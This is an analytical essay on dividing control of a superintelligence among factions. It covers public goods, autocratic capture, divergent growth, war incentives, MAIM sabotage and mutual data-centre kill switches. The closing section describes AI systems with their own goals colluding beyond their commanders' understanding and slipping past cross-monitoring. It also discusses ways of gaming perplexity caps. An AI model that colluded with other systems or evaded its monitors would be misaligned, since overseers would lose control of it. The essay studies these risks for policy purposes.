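Separate owners can also neglect things that all of them value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who cares about it benefits once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it.

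Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If they act independently, they all choose simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all agreed to create civilisations, each would get a value of 1,000, from a million galaxies worth a thousandth each. But any one of them would do slightly better still by creating simulations while the other 999,999 created civilisations.

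Forethought also works through an example with ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person first wants basic goods, and values each additional one less. They value a dollar spent on their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Simulations of the owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
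| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people fund a shared good together, it receives ten billion dollars for every dollar each of them gives up. If N owners each value a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on their private projects, they all gain by switching to the shared good when N × m is greater than 1. With ten billion owners, m only has to be more than one ten-billionth, but with four factions it has to be more than a quarter.

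So less can be lost by splitting the system among a few factions, but some loss is still possible. Suppose four factions have 100 units each, and every unit contributed to a shared good is worth 0.4 units to each of them. Each faction gets 100 if they all act separately and 400 × 0.4 = 160 if they all contribute. If one keeps its 100 units while the others contribute, it gets 220 and the others get 120 each. If two hold back, the contributors get only 80 each and would have done better to spend their units on themselves.

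A joint agent that maximised the sum of the four factions' utilities would avoid this problem without any special rule. It would count the value of a unit of the shared good once for each faction, and 4 × 0.4 is more than 1. The other solution is a contract, and Forethought considers one that takes effect only if everybody signs, so nobody can benefit without signing. Among a million owners, one stubborn or irrational person would block it. Lowering the threshold to 90% would bring back free riding, because few people's signatures would determine whether the contract took effect.

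Four factions could probably make a unanimous contract work, because each would know that the contract would fail without its signature. They would still be tempted to understate how much they cared about the shared good. Forethought raises the possibility that people might even alter their own minds so that they really stopped caring, and nobody would then ask them to contribute.

Separate owners might also cooperate without a contract. Some philosophers think that your choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a very large universe will choose. If you spend a dollar on something they all value, you learn that they are probably doing the same, so nobody can expect to free-ride. Forethought thinks this could be a powerful motive, but only for people who accept that way of deciding.

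The argument depends on what people turn out to want. Most people today seem to give a roughly fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good a dollar does. If that continued, coordination would not change how much they gave. The shared good might also be worthless or harmful, as in Forethought's example of a majority that pays for excessive punishment of wrongdoers. A faction that opposed the punishment would still be paying for it, and might reasonably prefer a smaller budget of its own.

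The first row of Forethought's table is a problem for anyone who wants a single system, because one person in control spends nothing on the shared good, just like ten billion people who can't cooperate. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under one or a few governments that can tax. An undivided system produces the gains only if many people have a say in what it does.

### The greatest prize for an autocrat

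An undivided superintelligence would be the most valuable thing anyone had ever had the chance to steal. Bostrom's own main worry about a singleton is that it might be a bad one. When a country has a terrible government, other countries may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better places. A bad singleton would have no independent countries outside it, so it would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

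Past dictators also needed soldiers who would obey them. Hibbard warns that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He thinks an AI designed to serve the values of all humans would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. But a system that obeys its principals would fully obey whoever took control of the chain of command, even if they ordered a coup.

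Suppose a would-be autocrat has a 10% chance of seizing any one system, the attempts are independent, and a seized system can't conquer the others. The table compares a single system with five equal ones.

| | One system | Five equal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one system to an autocrat | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of losing more than half of all capacity | 10% | 0.9% |
| Average share of capacity under an autocrat | 10% | 10% |

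Dividing the system makes tyranny everywhere much less likely but tyranny somewhere much more likely. Somebody who mainly wants free people to survive somewhere should therefore prefer five systems, while somebody who can't bear the thought of a single territory full of tortured minds, or who fears that one madman could destroy everything, should prefer one. Separate holders can also threaten each other's data centres, a danger a single holder doesn't face. If one stolen system could defeat the other four, the second row would be far too optimistic.

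The race to build such a system could itself concentrate power. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues against Plan C, a strategy Scott Alexander had defended. Under Plan C, the AI companies most concerned about safety would race ahead of the rest and pause together on the brink of dangerous superintelligence. They would use their lead to make one system safe, then release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objects that everyone in such a race thinks they are the good guys. He cites an earlier essay in which Alexander called violence a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for bad people as for good ones, and he thinks Plan C has the same flaw.

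Buterin argues that if several laboratories followed the plan, each would come to see the others' progress as a threat. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he expects the pressure to stay ahead to reward secrecy and shrink the circle of people leaders trust, until a few executives, advisers and officials make the decisions. He also doubts that this group would share the proceeds fairly. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he thinks national schemes for sharing wealth could leave most people in other countries with no legally binding claim.

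Alexander replied that Plan C was never his first choice. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree.

Buterin's criticism is strongest against a small group that builds a superintelligence alone and promises to share it later. It is weaker against factions that already control one together, since each can watch the others. A joint project could still leave out most of humanity. The nine founders in Forethought's plan would be a broader group than one company, but would exclude about 180 countries.

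Part of Buterin's remedy is to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive lead, which requires many systems. But he also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which different jurisdictions would physically hold different parts of one model's weights. This would divide custody of the system without splitting it into several systems, much as Forethought's plan would do with encryption. If running the model required three of five custodians, an autocrat with a 10% chance of capturing each would have only a 0.9% chance of capturing at least three, and could not run the model with just one or two.

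Under divided custody, the parts still have to be brought together in a data centre before the model can run, and whoever controls that building might be able to copy them. Dividing custody also protects the custodians more from a thief than from each other. Any three of the five could still agree to run the system for their own benefit, leaving the other two with no system to use and no share to take if they left.

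## Whether an agreed split would last as the parts grow

A faction's share of the system can shrink without anyone breaking the agreement, if the other factions' parts grow faster. Each part of a divided superintelligence would do research on improving itself, so a 60/40 split might become 90/10 or 50/50 within a few years.

### Three ways a 60/40 split can develop

Let x be a faction's capacity, meaning the total amount of work its AI can do. A simple equation for its growth is

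dx/dt = k x^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which capacity grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and e determines whether size helps. In percentage terms a faction grows at a rate of k x^e, which gives three cases:

- If e is zero, both factions grow by the same percentage, like two savings accounts with the same interest rate, and their shares never change.
- If e is positive, the larger faction grows by a higher percentage, so its lead widens.
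- If e is negative, the smaller faction grows by a higher percentage and gradually catches up.

The table shows the larger faction's share when k is 1 and the factions start with 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Start | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.5 | 60% | 56% | 55% | 51% |
| e = 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| e = 1 | 60% | 69% | 86% | – |

When e is 1, the factions have 1.5 and 0.67 at t = 1, and 6 and 1 at t = 1.5. The last cell is empty because the larger faction becomes infinite under the equation at t = 1.67, when the smaller one has only tripled. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but by then the larger faction might already be able to overpower the smaller one.

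### Better researchers, harder problems

The sign of e depends on whether, as an AI gets stronger, its research on improving itself speeds up faster than improvements get harder to find. A stronger AI does research faster, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work.

Economists study this using a number called r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI did all the research, progress would accelerate if r was above 1, hold steady at 1 and slow down below 1. An r above 1 therefore corresponds to a positive e. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would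 be ten times as fast after about 18 months.

A shortage of compute might also prevent an intelligence explosion, though Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the little data available suggest that better software alone could not produce one. Training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

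Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a lower r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The model adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast software efficiency is improving, since published estimates of this differ by a factor of ten.

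Past estimates of r may also be slightly too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Anyone who measured it after a company had bought more chips would attribute the whole gain to software, though part of it came from the chips. Davidson thinks this bias is probably small, given how AI companies seem to measure their progress.

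### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

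A positive e could produce such a jump, but so could a backlog of unused research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare chips to use it on. Measures of overall capability show less acceleration than the loss data, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

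METR also investigated Anthropic, with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports METR's main findings that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase.

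Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes both effects that determine e. Cotra estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

A blogger offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company's rate has doubled again yet, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain later. If e is positive, further speed-ups should follow.

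The evidence makes a positive e plausible but doesn't establish it. The table's e = 1 case is more extreme than the estimates of r support. If research speed is proportional to the amount of AI at work, e equals 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.07 for Tadepalli's central estimate of r and about 0.5 when r is 1.9.

### Equal software at the start

But two factions that took copies of the same weights could become more unequal even if e was negative. Both would face the same next problem, and the faction with 60% of the chips would have 50% more AI researchers working on it. The growth equation leaves this out because it treats a smaller faction as if it were at an earlier stage, with easier discoveries still ahead.

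The next table shows the larger faction's share of total capacity if the chips stay divided 60/40 and each side keeps its discoveries secret. It assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the amount of AI running. Tadepalli lists the estimates of 0.83, from computer chess, and 1.89, from language models.

| r | After the larger faction's software improves tenfold | After it improves a thousandfold |
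|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 69% |
| 0.83 | 74% | 86% |
| 1.07 | 77% | 96% |
| 1.89 | 81% | 99% |

The larger faction's share grows in every row. If r is below 1, the share eventually levels off, at 69% when r is 0.5 and 92% when r is 0.83. If r is 1 or more, the share keeps growing.

A treaty that fixes each side's compute doesn't necessarily fix its power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, although compute may still be the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Inspectors could count the chips every month and find a split of exactly 60% to 40%, while one faction was getting several times as much work out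 of each chip as the other.

### Copying the leader

A faction that has fallen behind can copy discoveries instead of making them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the growth equation with e = 1 to national economies after AGI. The largest economy eventually produces nearly all world output, but only if it starts with more than half. Otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves, grow as one bloc and overtake it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

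Forethought considers copying the best reason to doubt that a leader would outgrow everyone else. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also take apart any robot it manages to buy. And because most of the world's workers and machines are abroad, a leader would want to use its AI in foreign factories, which would put much of the new technology there too. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

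Factions that divided a superintelligence might find this easier than countries do. A faction with 60% would already hold more than half. If AIs did all the research, few humans would know anything worth leaking, and the faction could order its AIs to keep quiet.

With more than two factions, a majority could also exclude the rest from trade. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, unless a shared ideology or a reliable commitment convinced them that they would not be excluded next.

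### Why a declining faction might attack first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state may promise to treat its rival fairly later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. The rival knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

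Suppose control of everything the factions are dividing is worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 later. Today the smaller faction has a 40% chance of winning a war. By next year its chance will drop to 14%, as its share of capacity does in the growth equation when e is 1. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner gets everything from then on.

If the smaller faction fights now, it can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If it waits, the most the larger faction can give it this year is the whole 10. After that, the larger faction only has to offer what the smaller one could expect from a war next year, which is 14% of 90, minus 10, or 2.6.

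| | Smaller faction | Larger faction |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 50 |
| A 40/60 split that lasts | 40 | 60 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 12.6 | 87.4 |

Both factions would prefer the lasting split to a war, but the larger one can't commit to keeping it, so the smaller one attacks. The smaller faction doesn't have to be sure that it will fall behind. Suppose its chance of winning might stay at 40%, in which case it could expect 36 from peace. War would still be the better choice if it thought the drop was more than about 26% likely. The current evidence on r could easily lead a faction to think a drop is that likely.

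A slower change would be less dangerous. If the smaller faction's chance next year were at least one in three, the larger faction could keep the peace by giving it all of this year's 10. A more destructive war would also be less likely. If each side would lose more than 30 from the fighting itself, as threats to destroy data centres might ensure, the smaller faction would do better to accept its decline.

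Chan and colleagues see a similar danger between states. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

### Capping growth

The factions could try to remove the reason for war by limiting how fast anyone grows. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests agreements to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year. These are large and slow to build, so each side could see whether the other was complying and respond in the next round. But such limits don't stop software from improving, and Forethought warns that a country might secretly break a commitment to go slowly, hoping to overtake its rival before the rival found out.

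The factions would also struggle to agree on the terms of a cap, because a freeze would preserve the larger one's advantage, while an equal ceiling for both would let the smaller one catch up.

To limit software, they would need a way to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) tested how much such a cap might slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did, mainly because of later stages of training. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, the cap would at most halve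 the speed of progress.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model would have infinite perplexity if it never used the letter Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about discoveries that pile up unused. In Tadepalli's baseline, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. A faction that obeyed a cap for three years while its research continued at that pace would have a nearly sixteenfold improvement in reserve, and could use all of it as soon as it broke the agreement. Thieves could also steal it in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the perplexity cap, because even a temporary delay has value, but they would prefer to limit research on algorithms as well. That would require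 inspectors, or an AI enforcer, to know what each side's researchers were working on.

### Restoring the shares

Instead of limiting growth, the factions could measure their capacity at intervals and move chips from one to the other to restore the 60/40 split. This would work well if leads widened slowly. If e was 1 and one unit of time was a year, the larger faction would have 69% after 12 months and would have to hand over 13% of its capacity. Both factions would then be bigger and growing faster, so its share would return to 69% in another five and a half months, then in less than three months, then in about five weeks. If the factions needed six months to agree on the measurements, the transfers would soon come too late to keep the larger faction's share from passing 69%.

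Waiting would make each transfer harder to enforce. After 18 months without a transfer, the larger faction would have 86% of the total and would owe 30% of what it had to a rival that could no longer enforce the transfer.

Rebalancing also weakens each faction's incentive to grow. Under a 60/40 split, a faction that adds 100 units of capacity keeps 60 if it is the larger one and 40 if it is the smaller, and the rest goes to the other faction. Both would have a reason to hide their improvements, which is easy to do when the improvements are in software.

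### Pooling discoveries

If both factions shared every discovery, their software would stay equally good, and a 60/40 split of the chips would remain a 60/40 split of capacity. Each would also progress faster than it could alone. AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan similarly recommends making all AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders.

Pooling discoveries would address the cause of the divergence, but it depends on honesty. Suppose one faction has 60% of the chips and the other 40%, and each makes discoveries in proportion. If both share everything, each can use all the discoveries. If the larger faction secretly withholds its own but still receives its rival's, it can use 100% and the smaller faction only 40%. If it withholds just a quarter of its own, the smaller faction can use 85%. Either gap would grow if each discovery helped to produce the next.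 Inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a faction had hidden a discovery or never made it.

Sharing discoveries with the public would make cheating less tempting in one way, because outsiders could build on the published work and overtake a faction that relied on a few secrets. It would also give reckless groups the same methods. The factions might reasonably want to keep some discoveries, such as weapon designs, from the public, but each could then use that exception to justify withholding other discoveries.

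### Leaving space alone

A temporary lead becomes much more dangerous if the leader can use it to take resources that nobody owns. Forethought points out that a country far ahead in technology would eventually run out of things to discover, and the others would then catch up. But if it had 90% of the world economy when it claimed a matching share of the solar system's energy and materials, it would keep its 90% even after everyone had the same technology.

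Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a ban on taking resources from space would keep the factions' economies far smaller than they could become. Forethought suggests the ban could be temporary, or could start only when an intelligence explosion began or when the space economy reached 1% the size of the Earth's. A ban might be easier to agree on before anybody can profit from breaking it.

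The existing rules are weak. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but the United States lets companies extract resources there, and it is unclear which private uses would violate the treaty. A stricter ban would also have to hold when one faction was far enough ahead to ignore it. A faction that captured just 1% of the sun's output would have about ten million times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and its rivals' 40% share of the chips would then matter very little.

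## Whether separate superintelligences would fight

After a full separation, two commanders who disagree about almost everything would each have a superintelligence, with no authority above them. War would not be inevitable, because it would destroy chips, power stations and people that both sides want. But a faction that expected its rival to capture most of the sun's energy might decide to fight while it still could. Even if neither side expected to fall behind, peace would depend on whether attack was easier than defence, how much a first strike would achieve, and how well each side could observe the other.

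### Attack, defence and the first strike

Suppose two factions have split the chips 60/40, and each faction's military strength is proportional to its share. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win, neither faction can conquer the other, because the larger one is only 1.5 times as strong. If an attacker needs only half the defender's strength, either could conquer the other.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by weapon. A superintelligence could search its own software for flaws until it found no more, so defenders might do well in cyberwar. Biological weapons seem to favour the attacker, who needs only one virus that works, while the defender has to protect everybody. An AI 2040 co-author at AI Futures Project suggested that defensive measures in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough, but was discussing terrorists rather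 than rival states.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats AI's effect on this balance as an open question. It draws on interviews with senior national security experts, none of whom was confident of predicting the future. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the interviewers that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well militaries absorb it. Absorbing it takes time, which would let a rival respond to a new discovery, but a superintelligence with its own factories and drones might need much less time.

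The danger of war is greatest when an attacker could destroy most of its rival's weapons before the rival could use them. Suppose two equally strong factions would each get 50 from peace. In a war, each would lose 10 from the fighting, and the winner would get all 100.

| Chance that whoever strikes first wins | Value of striking first | Value of being struck first | When a faction should strike |
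|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | Never |
| 55% | 45 | 35 | If its rival is more than 33% likely to strike |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | If there is any chance that its rival will strike |
| 70% | 60 | 20 | Always |

In the second row, both factions prefer peace, but each should attack if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than one in three. Each knows that the other is reasoning this way, so a rumour could start a war that neither wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960, with nuclear weapons in mind.

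Nuclear powers reduce the fear of a first strike by hiding some of their missiles in submarines, which could retaliate after one. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 it has advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first deploys, undersea sensing would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

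Seeing more therefore isn't always safer. A faction feels calmer if it can see that its rival isn't preparing to attack, but knowing where all the rival's weapons are may tempt it to attack.

Research is harder to monitor than weapons such as submarines and missiles. Inspectors could count a faction's missiles every week and still not learn that its rival had just discovered how to disable them. If the factions had recently copied the same weights, each could estimate the other's research progress by asking its own system what it would have invented with the other side's chips. These estimates would become less reliable as the two systems developed separately.

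### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence together with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would let a rival build an AI that could dominate everyone else, or one that its makers might lose control of. The deterrence works in steps:

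1. Each state uses spies, satellites and hackers to watch its rivals' largest AI projects.
2. If a project seems close to giving one state dominance, the others warn that state to stop.
3. If it continues, they sabotage the project in secret, for example by corrupting the data used in training or damaging chips.
4. If that fails, they attack openly, first through the power supply or the cooling and finally with missiles aimed at the data centre.

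A faction that expects its rival to sabotage a bid for dominance should see no point in trying, provided the sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose peace is worth 50 to the faction, a successful bid 100 and a failed one 30. The bid is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 29%, so the sabotage has to work at least 71% of the time to deter the faction.

The proposal also includes ways to keep a crisis from escalating. States would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and let rivals see some of what happened inside.

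For two factions that already had superintelligences, MAIM would mean sabotaging projects meant to put the other side far ahead, such as a huge new data centre or the first fleet of solar collectors. This could give a smaller faction that was falling behind an alternative to all-out war, because wrecking a project usually takes far fewer resources than matching it.

But a faction can also get ahead through better software, which requires no new buildings that satellites could photograph. Its superintelligence would also guard its data centre, perhaps much better than today's security teams could. And if a data centre suddenly lost power, its owner might not be able to tell whether the cause was limited sabotage or the start of an invasion.

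### Data centres within the enemy's reach

Under MAIM, each side has to find a way through the other's defences, whereas the United States and China would give each other access in advance under AI 2040's mutually assured compute destruction.

The two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would then look for existing chips using sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. Each side would move its chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could check how the chips were being used.

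Each side would also give the other the means to destroy its data centres. Friedman describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which borders China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, each side could also hold kill switches for the other's data centres. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power built since the deal began. Either side could start this at any time, but would expect to lose its own data centres in return.

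AI Futures Project prefers progress under the deal to come mostly from more chips, because destroying the chips would reverse it, whereas the discovery of a better algorithm can't be undone. It would have companies publish their research, partly to give them less reason to invest in new algorithms.

The project calculates that a secret programme using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader suggested destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them, arguing that governments control physical objects better than ideas. A co-author of the plan replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but might give a large one if the world had given up those data centres.

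The plan also has to stop one side from outgrowing the other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The governments would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides could monitor. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that the governments would auction permits for a limited amount of automation and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds.

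### What happens before anyone presses the button

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computers but not how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and points out that treaties usually exist to replace contests like this, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do.

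The critic doubts the gap is accidental. A procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but a government could also accept the inspections and refuse to put its data centres within its rival's reach.

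The critic answered that the lack of structure would also make leaders less likely to sign. They would be accepting a definite danger, a rival's power over their economy, to reduce a vaguer one. An erratic president might press the button for reasons unrelated to AI.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal of attack. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect incoming missiles, and each side knows that the other can detect them. With AI, the equivalent signal might be a divided panel of experts concluding that a training run had probably become dangerous. Factions could make the signal clearer by agreeing on limits that inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in one training run, but a run within those limits could still produce a dangerous discovery.

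The two sides would also suffer unequal losses. Suppose the richer faction's economy is worth 100 and depends on data centres for half of that, while the poorer one's is worth 80 and depends on them for a fifth. After both lose their data centres, the richer faction has 50 and the poorer one 64. The poorer faction is now stronger, so it might sign the deal intending to trigger the destruction later. The critic worries that China could be in this position. To prevent this, the factions could set the exposed shares so that both would lose about the same fraction of their economies, and adjust them as their economies changed.

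Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places for the data centres, though both are sovereign countries that would make their own demands. Canada could threaten to cut off power to the Chinese data centres, and a later Canadian government might want them gone. He also argues that vulnerability can invite attack. Unlike a missile submarine, an exposed data centre can't survive a first strike and retaliate, so its owner may feel it has to use the machines before losing them. The rival might try to seize them, or destroy them after a false alarm.

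Friedman reports the project's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He would begin with narrow commitments and limited inspections, and add crisis hotlines, outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal. These would give factions some options between verbal protest and destruction. Kill switches that could destroy 1% of the chips at a time would also help, because a faction could then answer a small breach with a small penalty.

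### When a superintelligence trades and when it steals

Deterrence assumes that a superintelligence, or whoever commands it, will respond to incentives. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) examines how far incentives alone could restrain an AI that cares nothing for people and wants something they own, such as zinc. Thompson starts with a government strong enough to punish the AI and then weakens the humans' position step by step.

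| Humans' position | The AI's best choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish the AI | Trade | Punishing theft costs them less than putting up with it |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI | Take a little | The AI is patient |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Tax them | The AI is patient |
| The AI gets only one chance to take from them | Pay in advance | The AI doesn't much mind waiting for delivery |

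In the second case, an AI that takes everything drives people and their future output to its rival. If S is what it gets by taking everything at once, T is what it gets each period by taking a little, and s is what it gets each period after people have left, it should take a little when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where δ is how much it values a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, then δ has to be at least 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value stealing at 28 in total and restraint at 60. The third case has the same formula, but future output drops because people who expect to lose everything stop producing much. In the last case, people produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them, so there is little to steal.

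Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can back itself up and never has to die. An AI that needed people's output would have reason not to ruin them, though they would still be worse off than under a government that could punish theft.

The model doesn't settle whether two superintelligences would fight, because Thompson assumes that equally strong ones can't steal from each other. The same reasoning can be extended to them, but it supports peace only when neither could win outright. Suppose peace gives each faction 50 a year, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 70 in the first year and 30 a year afterward, because trade stops and both sides rearm. Under the formula, a faction should keep the peace if δ is at least 0.5, so a more patient faction has more reason to do so.

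Now suppose that the attack would decide everything. The attacker gets only 30 in the first year because of the damage, but has a 55% chance of getting 100 a year afterwards and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected income in later years is therefore 55 a year, compared with 50 from peace, so attacking is the better choice if δ is more than 0.8. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it would make war more attractive, because the attacker would lose income for one year in return for a higher expected income in every later year. An obedient system would be as patient as its commander, and a ruler who expected to live for thousands of years might be very patient.

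Two similar systems might also have less to trade than an AI and humans do. Thompson suggests that an AI could leave zinc to people because it had better uses for its time. Two copies of the same weights are good at the same things, so they would gain mainly from trading different raw materials and discoveries.

Small thefts are another problem. In Thompson's first case, people tolerate a theft if they would lose more by punishing it than they lost to the thief. If a faction would lose 10 units in a war, it might let its rival take 1 unit, and then another. To deter this, a faction would need penalties it could impose with little loss to itself, or a reputation for responding to every breach even at a loss.

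### If the rival systems agree with each other

Thompson points out that if the superintelligences collude, people can no longer get better treatment by moving to a rival. Commanders who fear war might be relieved to see their systems cooperate, but if the systems collude, neither commander could rely on their own to resist the other's.

Systems that faithfully obeyed opposed commanders would have no reason to betray them. Systems with goals of their own are the danger, because they could promise each other a share of the future that neither commander would have agreed to. Rival AIs do this in one of AI Futures Project's fictional scenarios.

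Such a bargain might look like a successful peace treaty from the outside. AI 2040 ends with humans giving AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the AIs of different countries would resolve their conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". This could be an excellent way to avoid war if the AIs were loyal, but if they weren't, their commanders would have approved a deal they couldn't understand and then handed over the weapons they might have used to resist it.

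The plan has AIs from other companies and countries watch each system's actions and report anything suspicious to humans. It would also limit data centres' connections so severely that smuggling out a system's weights would take decades. This limit is a good defence against escape but a weaker one against collusion, because two systems could agree on a deal in a few sentences. Factions could make collusion harder by training their systems separately and having humans carry messages between them. But slow, limited communication would be a handicap in a crisis, when the systems might need to clear up a false alarm within minutes.

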